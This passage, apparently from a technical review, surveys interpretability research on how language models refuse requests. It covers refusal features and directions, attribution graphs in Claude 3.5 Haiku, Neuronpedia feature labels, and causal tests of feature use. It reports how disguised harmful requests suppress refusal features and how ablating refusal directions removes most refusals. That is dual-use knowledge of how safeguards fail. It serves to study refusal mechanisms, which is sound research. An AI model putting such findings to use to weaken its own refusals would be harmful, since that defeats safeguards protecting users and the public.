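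Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful requests that the models answered with plainly worded versions that they refused. On the disguised versions, the refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less in Llama. The harm features were 49% less active in Gemma but only 10% less in Llama. Llama apparently detected most of the harm and still answered, which matches what Zhao and colleagues found for some disguised requests. In Gemma, the rewording may have removed the words that activate its harm features.

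Classifiers trained on the same models support this reading. Yeo and colleagues trained one on Llama's full activations to distinguish plainly harmful requests from harmless ones, and it classified as harmful about 97% of the disguised requests that Llama had answered. A classifier that used only the refusal features counted 66% of these requests as harmless, consistent with Llama having answered them. So the shared features track refusal more closely than harm, regardless of their labels.

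### The refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced refusals in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found more than two stages. They used cross-layer transcoders instead of SAEs. An SAE reconstructs an activation, while a transcoder predicts the output of the model's MLP layers from their input, so its features represent steps of computation. Each feature can also write to several later layers, so patching it is not the same as moving along a single decoder vector. The team used attribution graphs to estimate how much each feature contributed to other features and to the first word of the reply.

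In the graph for a direct request to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, and then features for requests about dangerous weapons. The features for weapons requests combine with features for dialogue between a user and an assistant to activate features for harmful requests in general and for refusal, which make "I" more likely as the first word of the response.

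An experiment tested whether the topic alone is enough to cause a refusal. In one conversation, the model had written the word "bomb" but had not yet connected it to the user's request for instructions. Activating a feature for making a bomb at that point activated features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately. Features that respond to the word "bomb" more generally raised the probability of refusal to at most 6% at any strength. The specific feature had to be activated at ten times the level it reached later in the same reply, so the experiment shows what the feature can do when strongly activated. The edit also worked only when attention could change in response. Attribution graphs do not explain how attention patterns form, so the graph is missing part of the path from harm to refusal.

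Researchers can also use transcoders to estimate how strongly features are connected independently of any one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues started from a feature for harmful requests and found features for specific harms upstream of it and refusal features downstream. They checked this on 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential and strongly connected to one another.

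Features for specific harms, such as backdoors in software, were active mostly on ordinary text like that used in pretraining, while features for harmful requests in general were active mostly in chats. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The team hypothesizes that the model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to a general category of harmful requests, which triggers refusal. The OLMo-3 result is consistent with this, because the refusal direction in that chat model barely resembled the one in its base model.

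This is good independent support for a path from harm to refusal, because the model, the kind of feature and the method all differ from those of Yeo and colleagues. It also shows a weakness of the overlap rule. A feature for harmful requests in general would be active in all seven categories, so it would count as a refusal feature under the rule, while Lindsey and colleagues place it a step before refusal.

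### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Models also decline requests that involve no harm, such as those that are incomplete or that call for something the model cannot do, like transcribing audio. Joad and colleagues compared eleven kinds of non-compliance in versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each kind from 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 harmless ones.

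In Gemma, these directions typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs are nearly perpendicular. Sampling error does not explain the differences, because directions from repeated samples of a single kind had average similarities above 0.95. The table covers eight of the eleven kinds. Its second column compares each direction with the one for harmful requests in general. The third gives the main reason the model gave for refusing harmful prompts after the team added the direction. The last gives the percentage of prompts of each kind that Gemma still refused after the team removed a direction derived from safety prompts.

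| Kind of request | Cosine with general harm | Main reason given when steered | Still declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in general | 1.00 | Safety (100%) | 11% |
| Help with crime | 0.73 | Safety (88%) | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | Safety (72%) | 0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.51 | Safety (100%) | 6% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 0.31 | Lack of ability (92%) | 45% |
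| Unsupported tasks | 0.30 | Lack of ability (100%) | 45% |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.23 | Lack of ability (100%) | 45% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | Unclear request (76%) | 34% |

The upper and lower halves of the table form two clusters. In the upper cluster, the directions for crime and hate speech have a similarity of 0.92, which agrees well with the consistent refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues report. The larger differences are mostly between refusing harmful requests and declining for other reasons.

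Steering had much the same effect with every direction. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each. In Gemma, steering with any of the eleven directions at the main strength raised the refusal rate above 90% for both harmful and harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single knob that makes the model refuse more of everything.

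But the directions' effects can differ only slightly when a model refuses nearly every prompt. At a lower strength, the direction for incomplete requests led Gemma to refuse 94% of harmful and 47% of harmless prompts, while the direction for crime led it to refuse every prompt of both kinds. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the results become nearly identical as strength increases. The directions share a general trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, but some cause excessive refusal of harmless prompts at much lower strengths than others.

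The directions differ most in how they make the model refuse. When steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it declined to explain how to steal money, saying that it is an AI and cannot act in the world. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it did not understand the question. These differences were clearest in Gemma. In Llama, the direction for unsupported tasks most often produced complaints that the request was unclear. In Qwen, 60% of the replies under the direction for incomplete requests were not refusals.

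These reasons could depend on the topics of the prompts that defined each direction. To test this, the team rewrote safety prompts to keep their subject but ask for something the model cannot do, and then rebuilt the direction. Steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited a lack of ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting other kinds of request as harmful ones raised the number that cited safety from 26 to between 30 and 33.

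The second change is substantial when compared with the original directions instead of the unedited model, which supplies the starting figure and makes the change look small. The original directions for unsupported tasks and for treating the model as a person had produced refusals about ability almost exclusively, while the change led to 30 or more safety refusals out of 50. Two other rewritings had no effect, perhaps because the requests remained recognizably harmful. The stated reason for refusing seems to depend more on the kind of refusal a direction captures than on the subject of its prompts.

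### Shared features and style features

Joad and colleagues attribute the common trade-off to a core of features that all eleven kinds share, and the differences in style to features specific to a few kinds. In a direct test, they took the ten features with the largest difference in activation frequency for each kind, averaged their decoder vectors, and steered with the result. The model again refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless, as the steering strength increased, while random sets of ten features had much weaker effects.

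Their figures for the size of the core are less convincing. They ranked the features for each kind and kept the top 1,000 of 16,384. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features were in all eleven lists. But the team read the features at a single token position, where most of an SAE's features are never active, so lists this long may include many features with little connection to refusal.

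Comparing the directions themselves strengthens this doubt. At layer 20, the directions for hate speech and for one dataset's safety requests have a cosine similarity of 0.88, and their lists share 771 features. The directions for hate speech and for treating the model as a person have a similarity of 0.42, but their lists share 936. If the overlap between lists measured what the refusals have in common, the more similar pair should share more features.

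The shared features are also hard to name. Joad and colleagues had a language model label each one from the prompts that activate it most. One feature's label was about commissioned messages that harm the public when the prompts came from all the datasets, but about unsupported types of media when they came only from requests beyond the model's abilities. The feature may respond to something these requests share, or to several unrelated things.

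The last column of the table is stronger evidence that refusals have separate components. Removing the safety direction eliminated nearly all of Gemma's refusals over crime and hate speech but left a third to nearly half of those in the lower cluster. Llama and Qwen showed a similar but less regular pattern, with 11% to 49% remaining. The team chose prompts that Gemma had refused, so the figures for Llama and Qwen are not before-and-after comparisons.

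Ablation results also depend on which prompts define the direction. In a wider test on Gemma, removing any one of the eleven directions changed at most 14% of refusals, though adding any of them at full strength made the model refuse nearly everything. Removing a direction derived from a mixture of all the kinds of prompt changed most refusals, which suggests a common component. A direction can evidently be sufficient to cause refusal without being necessary for it, possibly because other features become active after the first ones are removed.

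### One feature for the opening word

Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives the most detailed account in this group of how a model declines, but it studies knowledge abstention in Qwen3-1.7B rather than harm. All 147 abstentions were responses to questions about events after the model's training data ends, and nearly all began with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei did not test whether the direction behind these abstentions is the same as the direction for refusing harmful requests.

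Among the features that make up this direction, only the opening-word feature was shown to have a causal effect. The apology feature was active on 97% of abstentions, but no apology appeared in the replies. Adding it never made the model begin with an apology, even at strengths that were more than enough for the opening-word feature to work. A feature can therefore be reliably active when a model declines in a certain way without causing the wording associated with that feature.

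A cautious opening also doesn't reliably stop the model from stating a fact it knows. Kazei used a direction from a classifier to push the model towards abstaining on 30 questions it had answered correctly. At the highest strength, every reply opened like an abstention, but 53% still gave the correct answer. Pushing it away from abstaining turned most abstentions into wrong answers, so the model had not been withholding facts it knew.

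The classifier's direction, the opening-word feature's decoder vector, and a direction that Kazei optimized to produce the opening had nearly the same effect, although they are 50 to 81 degrees apart. The eleven directions in Gemma also shared an effect on behaviour despite pointing in different directions. The SAE captures only about half of the variance in these activations, so it may lack features that matter for the decision.

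Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3-1.7B appear to have opposite defaults for unknown facts. In Claude, Lindsey and colleagues found features for being unable to answer that are active by default in any chat. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on a question about an unknown person, the model made up an answer. Qwen3-1.7B seems to attempt an answer by default, and Kazei found no feature that marks a wrong answer in the way the opening-word feature marks an abstention. Llama 3.2 3B is closer to Claude, since it abstained on 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suspects that post-training determines which default a model has.

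## How a patched feature is inspected on its dashboard

Names such as "scam" and "infectious disease" come from a feature's dashboard, a web page that gathers evidence about what activates the feature and what it writes. When patching a feature changes a refusal, researchers usually check its dashboard to find out what the feature might mean. The dashboard is easy to misread because each part comes from a different calculation, and none of them measures refusal.

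The best-known collection of dashboards is Neuronpedia, an open-source site created by Johnny Lin, where people can search 50 million features and other vectors. It hosts the SAE for layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B in which Lee, Breck and Arditi found features that can make the model refuse borderline requests. The machine-written labels for three of those features were wrong, too mild or too vague.

### The parts of a dashboard

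To build a dashboard, Neuronpedia runs a sample of text through the model and records the feature's activation at every token. For the layer 5 SAE, the sample is 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each from the Pile, or about 4.7 million tokens. The passages with the highest activations, called the top-activating texts, are the most direct evidence of what a feature detects, but they show only its strongest activations.

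The activation density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Neuronpedia gives 0.399% for the feature that Lee, Breck and Arditi call "death", which is about 18,800 tokens in the sample, so someone who reads the 20 strongest examples sees roughly one in a thousand of the feature's activations. This density is close to the SAE's average of 0.415%, or about 68 of 16,384 features active per token. A much higher density would suggest that the feature tracks something very common, while a much lower one may mean that the sample has too few examples to support any label.

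A histogram shows how often the feature takes each value when it is active. A researcher can use the histogram to check whether the value on the patched prompt is ordinary or extreme for that feature.

All of these statistics depend on the sample. The Pile is older than Gemma's chat template and so does not contain it. The refusal features that Yeo and colleagues found are most active on template tokens, so a dashboard built from the Pile cannot show that activity. The layer 5 dashboards also describe the base model, while Lee, Breck and Arditi edited the chat version. Some newer dashboards use conversations instead. Neuronpedia's dashboards for one SAE, trained on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, use 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens, about 26 times as much text. Even in this sample, one feature has a listed density of 0.000%, which means it was active on fewer than about 600 of the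 122 million tokens, and possibly on none.

The lists of promoted and suppressed words come from the model's weights and require no text. The calculation, called the logit lens, treats the decoder vector as if it were the final residual-stream vector and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell(d_i) = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

LN is the model's last normalization step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. The dashboard shows the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.

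The list of promoted tokens is informative for the feature that Lee, Breck and Arditi call "domination". Its published label is "concepts related to leadership and control", but Neuronpedia lists "dominar" (Spanish and Portuguese for "dominate") as the most promoted token, and "mastery", "Conquer", "dominate" and "domination" are also in the top ten. The death feature's list begins with "UnusedPrivate", "Meksiku" and "CloseOperation", and nothing in it concerns death, protests or police. The second most suppressed token is an Arabic word for "life", but this may be a coincidence, since the other suppressed tokens are unrelated fragments and one or two of any twenty tokens from a huge vocabulary will often seem relevant.

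The logit lens also leaves out the 20 layers between this SAE and the output. An early feature may matter because of what those layers compute from it, so it can have an effect even if its list of words is incoherent.

The panel of similar features ranks other features by their cosine similarity to the patched feature. Two features that point in similar directions can still be active on different texts, because each has its own encoder vector and threshold. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features close to a probe's direction (the direction used by a classifier trained on activations) tend to steer about equally well, so if a patched feature has a near neighbour, the neighbour is worth patching too.

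Visitors can also steer the model with the feature and read the reply, using controls for strength, temperature and random seed. This quickly tests what the feature can do, but it doesn't show what the feature did in an unedited refusal, and a single reply may depend on the seed.

### How labels are written and scored

Another language model usually writes the label at the top of the page. According to Neuronpedia's site guide, *SAE Features*, this model receives the feature's top activations and generates an explanation of what the feature seems to be about. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) labelled 36,864 features of the small model SmolLM2. They collected the 16 contexts that activated each feature most strongly, marked the active token in each, and asked GPT-5 mini for a short description.

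This recipe can produce wrong labels because the labelling model's input leaves out weaker activations and similar texts on which the feature is inactive. The model also has to give one short description even if the feature responds to two unrelated things. The label of the death feature, "references to incidents involving protests and law enforcement", may be such an error. Lee, Breck and Arditi looked at the top activations and found that the feature is most active after words related to death. News reports about people killed at protests would fit both descriptions, so a labelling model given several of them could easily have produced the wrong one.

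Different labelling methods can also produce different labels for the same feature. Neuronpedia shows three for one feature at layer 18. GPT-4o mini described it broadly, as assertions about the behaviour and structure of code. One Gemini model described it more narrowly, as code snippets with two particular functions, and another gave the label "expect followed by assertion". The Gemini labels came from a method that also uses the words the feature promotes. All three labels could be true, but they would lead a reader to expect different things of the feature. None of them had a score, and neither did the label "EdittestAIfTheSam*Is" on another Neuronpedia page.

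When a label has a score, the score usually measures how well a judge model can use the label to predict the feature's activations. In the common method, detection, the judge receives the label and some new passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. The score is how often the judge is right, or a similar measure of accuracy. In a related method, simulation, the judge predicts how active the feature is at each token.

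A label's score depends heavily on the comparison passages. If the passages that activate the death feature mostly report killings at protests, and the comparison passages are random text about cooking or software, the label about protests would get a high score. To expose the mistake, the test would need to include passages about protests at which nobody died and passages about deaths unrelated to protests.

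*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) collects other objections to these scores. One earlier study found that labels for SAE features scored about as well when the transformer had random weights as when it had been trained. Another found that a high score doesn't necessarily predict the effect of editing the feature, which is the more serious problem for a study of patching.

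### One label for many features

McCann objects that an accurate label may fit many features. McCann reanalysed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features across 18 layers.

Picking out one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information. On average, a label supplied 6.65 bits, a loss of 2.85 bits, which is equivalent to leaving a choice among $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ features. A claim that "the model uses a plural-noun feature" therefore doesn't identify which feature if it relies on such a label.

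These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical SAE, because Marks and colleagues studied tasks such as verb agreement, for which many of the important features concern singular and plural nouns. McCann argues that machine-written labels should collide at least as often. Exact repeats may well be rarer, since machine-written labels are often longer than the hand-written ones, which averaged three words, but near-repeats are easy to find. In the layer 5 SAE, Neuronpedia labels feature 2213 "phrases involving complex causes and effects, particularly in scientific or medical contexts", another feature "phrases related to causes and effects", and a third "phrases related to causation and negative outcomes". At layer 13, a feature for protests "involving conflict or police involvement" has almost the same label as the death feature.

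Detection scores can't reveal such collisions, because they test each feature separately. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature $f$ with others active on much the same text. For each such neighbour $g$, the judge sees one passage that activates only $f$ and one that activates only $g$, and must use $f$'s label to tell which is which. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, which is chance. McCann has not yet run this test, which by the paper's estimate needs about 32 times as many calls to the judge as a single detection score.

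Collisions could also cause someone who searches Neuronpedia's labels for "death" to miss the death feature. Marcílio-Jr and Eler's map of SmolLM2 has a similar limitation because it places features whose labels have similar meanings near one another, regardless of what the features do in the model.

### Features that detect and features that write

A label based on activating texts describes what activates a feature through the encoder, while a patch acts through the decoder vector. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often a feature's input and output sides agree. They gave each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest.

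For the input score, they took up to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and found the most active token in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens and $\ell$ the set of 20 promoted tokens, the score is the share of $T$ that is also in $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they steered the model strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at its next-token predictions. Let $r$ be the rank of the most likely of the 20 tokens, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

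$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

A feature with a high output score makes the model more likely to produce the words on its dashboard.

When 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were scored, those in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both. For instance, a feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering with it had no visible effect at low strength, and stronger steering eventually made the model repeat "school", as though it were continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score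 of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Given this result, the promoted words listed for an early feature, such as one at layer 5, probably reflect what the feature detects more than what the model will write. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output, so a decoder vector that resembles the embedding of "domination" will promote that word in the logit lens, even if the feature mainly detects it.

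Liu and Deng provide good evidence for this reading by comparing models. For each feature, they use the weights alone to calculate two lists of tokens, one for the tokens that its encoder vector detects and one for the tokens that its decoder vector promotes. They count a list as coherent if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices for input and output, the early layers had many features with coherent lists of detected tokens but almost none with coherent lists of promoted tokens, and the late layers had the reverse. In Gemma, both kinds of list were most often coherent in the early and late layers.

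On average, about a quarter of the features in a Gemma layer had a coherent list of promoted tokens. The exact share depends on cutoffs Liu and Deng chose, but a separate language model's classifications largely matched theirs (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

A feature without a coherent list may still do something important. Liu and Deng also multiplied decoder vectors by the matrices that determine where the next layer's attention heads attend. Some features strongly affect which positions a token position attends to, and others affect how much attention it receives. Zeroing features of the first kind typically changed attention from that position at least 43 times as much as zeroing a comparison feature. For the second kind, the ratio was between 9 and 37. A dashboard that shows only texts and words would not show these roles, which could matter for refusal because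 attention carries the signal from the request to the tokens where the reply begins.

Arad and colleagues use the output score to filter features for steering. On the AxBench test with Gemma-2-9B, their best filtered scores were about three times the SAE scores published in *AxBench*. But their unfiltered scores were already higher than the published ones, at 0.293 for layer 20 and 0.387 for layer 31. Filtering raised them to 0.546 and 0.470, gains of 86% and 21%. The filter also drops every concept whose feature has a low output score, so the filtered averages cover an easier set of concepts than those of the competing methods.

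However, the output score is a poor filter for finding causes of refusal. It measures whether a feature promotes its own words, and a feature for infectious disease can cause a refusal without making the model write "disease" next. Lee, Breck and Arditi made the model refuse by adding features at layer 5, where output scores are typically near zero.

### Refusal features labelled as punctuation or code

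Labels can be especially unhelpful for features selected by their effect on refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features that affect refusal, then sorted them by their Neuronpedia labels. The table shows the result for the 110 features they first found in Llama.

| Theme of the label | Features |
|---|---|
| Punctuation | 22 |
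| Programming | 4 |
| Harm, violence or safety | 7 |
| Sexual themes | 7 |
| Support or guidance | 5 |
| Morality | 3 |
| Uncertainty | 3 |
| No clear theme | 59 |

Programming and punctuation account for 26 of the 51 features to which Prakash and colleagues gave a theme, but only about a quarter of the full set, because more than half of the features have no clear theme. Their statement that a majority of the features concern programming and punctuation is therefore true only of the themed features. In Gemma, the team classed 477 of 839 themed labels as programming or punctuation by searching for words such as "code", which can also occur in labels about law.

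They suggest that the text used to write the labels may be unsuitable, or that the features encode general grammatical structure. The first explanation is plausible for features that are active on the chat template. The template consists of markers that resemble code or formatting, and the Pile doesn't contain it, so a labelling model would be given only the nearest equivalents. A feature may also be active on a full stop because the model uses that position to summarize the preceding sentence. A label based on the active token would then be "punctuation" and omit what the sentence was about.

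Some of the features may have little to do with refusal. Prakash and colleagues tested features in small groups, so they could have kept an irrelevant one because of the others in its group, though they required it to turn up in repeated runs. Labels of this kind are also common in general. Marcílio-Jr and Eler found large clusters for punctuation and programming in an unselected set of SmolLM2 features. To tell whether such labels are unusually common among refusal features, one would need to know how common they are among random features from the same SAE.

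Prakash and colleagues also tested whether people agree with categories based on activations. They used a dataset with five kinds of unsafe request: dangerous or sensitive topics, false information, privacy violations, copyright violations and triggers for offensive language. They assigned each feature every category containing a prompt that activated it. Three annotators saw the label and the five strongest examples for each of 70 features, 40 from the search and 30 chosen at random. They picked all the categories that applied, or none. The majority choice matched the activation-based categories only 13.42% of the time, with partial credit for finding some of a feature's categories.

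The authors suspect that the SAE was too small to separate the concepts cleanly. But the rule for assigning categories explains at least part of the disagreement, because a feature only had to be active on one prompt in a category to receive it. Of the 23 random features that were active on any of these prompts, 15 received all five categories. If one of those 15 responded to commas, an annotator who noticed this and chose "none" would have been marked wrong. The result therefore casts more doubt on inferring a feature's meaning from its activity alone than on people's ability to interpret features.

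### Inspecting a feature after a patch

Yeo and colleagues advise researchers to confirm that a feature affects refusal before considering whether its label makes sense. One of the refusal features they found in Llama is labeled "references to advertising and promotional content", so anyone searching by label would have skipped it. Conversely, a feature with a convincing label about danger may have no effect on the reply.

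Their order has a cost. Someone who already knows that a feature affects refusal may start to see caution or danger in any text that activates it. To limit this, the researcher can write down what the feature seems to mean, and what reason it should lead the model to give, before reading the edited reply. The inspection itself can then proceed in this order:

1. Find the tokens of the patched prompt on which the feature is active, and how active it is there.
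2. Check whether those tokens, and the text before them, fit the label.
3. Read examples of middling strength as well as the strongest ones, especially examples close to the value on the prompt.
4. Look at the words that the decoder vector promotes, bearing in mind how early the layer is.
5. Compare the edited reply with the prediction, and with replies produced by the refusal direction and by other features.

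The first step is to check whether the feature was active on the prompt. Lee, Breck and Arditi ranked features by slope rather than by activity, so the death feature may have been off throughout the request about bacteria. If it was off, it played no part in how the unedited model handled the request, and the inquiry can end there. The prompt has to be run through the chat model with its template, because activations in the base model may differ.

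For the second step, Neuronpedia lets visitors enter their own text and see the feature's activations. Testing two invented sentences, one about a peaceful march watched by police and one about a grandmother who died in her sleep, would largely settle what to call the death feature. If only the second activates it, the published label is wrong.

Examples with moderate activations matter because a feature can be much less specific than its strongest examples suggest. Suppose a feature's strongest examples are all obituaries, with activations around 30, but it also activates at around 5 on text about anything that ends, such as a contract or a football season. If its activation on the patched prompt is 4, "death" is the wrong label for what it detected there.

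The domination feature shows why the last two steps are useful. Its promoted words are about overpowering someone, while its label, about leadership and control, might lead a reader to expect a reply about managing people. The edited reply to the request about hugging called a hug without consent a form of assault, which fits "domination" better than "leadership". This is only modest support for the name, because the refusal direction also produced a reply about consent.

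Feature 2213 is the hardest of the three to interpret, and Lee, Breck and Arditi listed it as a puzzle for future work. One reader connected it with complicated processes that end in disaster, after noticing that it was active mostly on innocuous tokens at the ends of phrases. The phrases tended to describe a legal, medical or social process that led to something like cancer, sexual abuse or poisoning. The features most similar to 2213 also fitted this interpretation.

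The account improves on the published label, but it is still a hypothesis. One test would be to check whether the feature activates on text about equally complicated processes that end well, such as a long series of treatments that cures a patient. Another would be McCann's comparison with the neighbouring feature for "causation and negative outcomes", whose label is close to the reader's account of 2213. The study also reports no replies generated with 2213 added, so nobody has checked whether the model would refuse and cite a disastrous chain of events.

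## Whether the model uses a feature at the values it normally takes

A model might not rely on a feature for ordinary refusals, even if the feature's label is accurate and amplifying it makes the model refuse. Che and Li therefore separate four claims about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature tracks the concept | It separates the two kinds of input on new examples |
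| Control | Editing the feature changes the behaviour | Steering has an effect at a value the researcher has checked and compared with the natural range |
| Sufficiency | The feature's normal values are enough for the behaviour | Copying such a value into an input without the behaviour produces it |
| Use | The model depends on the feature | Taking the normal value away weakens the behaviour, or restoring it after an earlier edit brings the behaviour back |

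A feature's natural range is the values it takes on real, unedited inputs. Steering often goes far beyond this range, and a large enough push may set off computations that never happen on real text. To test sufficiency and use, Che and Li therefore rely only on values they have observed on natural inputs.

### Installation, removal and rescue

The tests need matched pairs of inputs. In each pair, the model is more likely to show the behaviour on the target input $c_1$ than on the comparison input $c_0$. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ be the feature's values on the two inputs, and let $Y(c, z)$ be the behaviour on input $c$ when the feature has the value $z$. The average difference without any edit is the natural contrast:

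$$\Delta_{\text{nat}} = \mathbb{E}[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)]$$

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input. The share of the contrast that it reproduces is

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{1}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\big]$$

Removal copies the comparison's value into the target input. The share that it eliminates is

$$\rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{1}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_1, Z_0)\big]$$

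Downstream rescue begins with a separate edit earlier in the model that changes both the feature and the behaviour on the target input. The researcher leaves that edit in place and restores the feature to its natural value at its own layer. If $Y_U$ is the behaviour after the earlier edit and $Y_{U+R}$ the behaviour after the restoration, then

$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y_{U+R} - Y_U]}{\mathbb{E}[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y_U]}$$

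is the share of the earlier edit's effect that the restoration reverses.

In one experiment, Che and Li gave Llama 3.1 8B 400 questions about names known to the model and 400 matched questions about unknown names, and counted how often it declined to answer for lack of knowledge. It declined on 120 of the known names and 299 of the unknown ones, a contrast of 179. Che and Li then copied values along a direction that separates the two groups, found by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's.

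Installing the unknown names' values raised abstentions on known names from 120 to 280, which is 160/179, or 0.89, of the contrast. Removal lowered abstentions on unknown names only from 299 to 287, or 0.07 of the contrast. In the rescue test, an edit three layers earlier lowered abstentions from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction raised them to 262, reversing 13/50, or 0.26, of the drop. The direction's normal values are therefore nearly enough to make Llama abstain, but Llama hardly depends on them at the token where Che and Li made the edit.

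Che and Li measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue fractions, because each test can miss a feature that matters. If two components carry the same information, removing one may change nothing, but restoring one after an edit has disrupted both may bring the behaviour back. If the behaviour depends on both components at once, removing either one stops it, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

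### Features for known and unknown names

Che and Li's main audit covers two published features in Gemma 2 2B, one for names the model knows and one for names it does not. Both features concern whether the model declines to answer because it lacks knowledge, so the audit is not evidence about how models refuse harmful requests. It is relevant to refusal because researchers have found and tested refusal features in much the same way.

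In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) had the base model complete facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names. After excluding features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, they chose those with the largest minimum gap across the four types of name. The selected features respond differently to "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Joordan".

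Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat model by adding the unknown-name feature's decoder vector, scaled to about twice the length of the residual-stream vector. The model then declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about where LeBron James was born. Steering with the known-name feature made it invent a birth date for a made-up player. In another experiment, they changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name feature's decoder vector, and abstentions fell sharply.

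Che and Li confirmed that the features track familiarity and that steering works. On 800 held-out names, the known-name feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-name feature did so with 0.75 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Steering with the unknown-name feature raised abstention on 400 questions from 33% to 79%. Scoring the same steered replies by phrase matching, the method Ferrando and colleagues used, gave 92%, so some of the near-universal abstention they reported may come from their scoring method.

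### The same features at ordinary values

Che and Li then tested the unknown-name feature at an ordinary value. On 400 new questions about unknown names, the unedited model abstained 37.0% of the time. They set the feature at the name's last token to about 15.5, the 95th percentile of its values on unedited questions. Abstention rose to 38.5%, a change of 1.5 percentage points with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting the feature to 117.8, the value the published steering reaches, raised abstention to 49.0%, but the feature never exceeded 31.7 on the unedited questions.

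Even the extreme value raised abstention by only 12 points here, compared with 46 points for the published steering. The published steering edited every token from the name to the end of the prompt, while this experiment edited one. The gap between 46 points and the 1.5 points from an ordinary value therefore reflects both the number of edited tokens and the feature's value. Comparing 12 points with 1.5 isolates the effect of the value because both results come from editing a single token. This comparison doesn't show whether ordinary values at all of those tokens would raise abstention more.

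For the known-name feature, Che and Li used questions that name the same thing in two ways, such as "What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" On 500 pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points over the rare one and also raised the feature's activation. Copying the whole residual-stream vector at that token from the common-name question into the rare-name question raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the feature's value changed it by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6). This is the most convincing result in the audit because the subject of the question stays the same and the whole-vector copy shows that the relevant information is at that token, even though the feature doesn't carry it.

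The table gives the results for all matched pairs, with 95% intervals. The dense directions are differences between average activations, as in the Llama example, and do not depend on an SAE.

| What was copied | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run |
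| Dense direction, Gemma | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Dense direction, Llama | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Agreement features, decoder vectors | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |
| Agreement features, matched encoder values | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) | 0.56 (0.47 to 0.65) |

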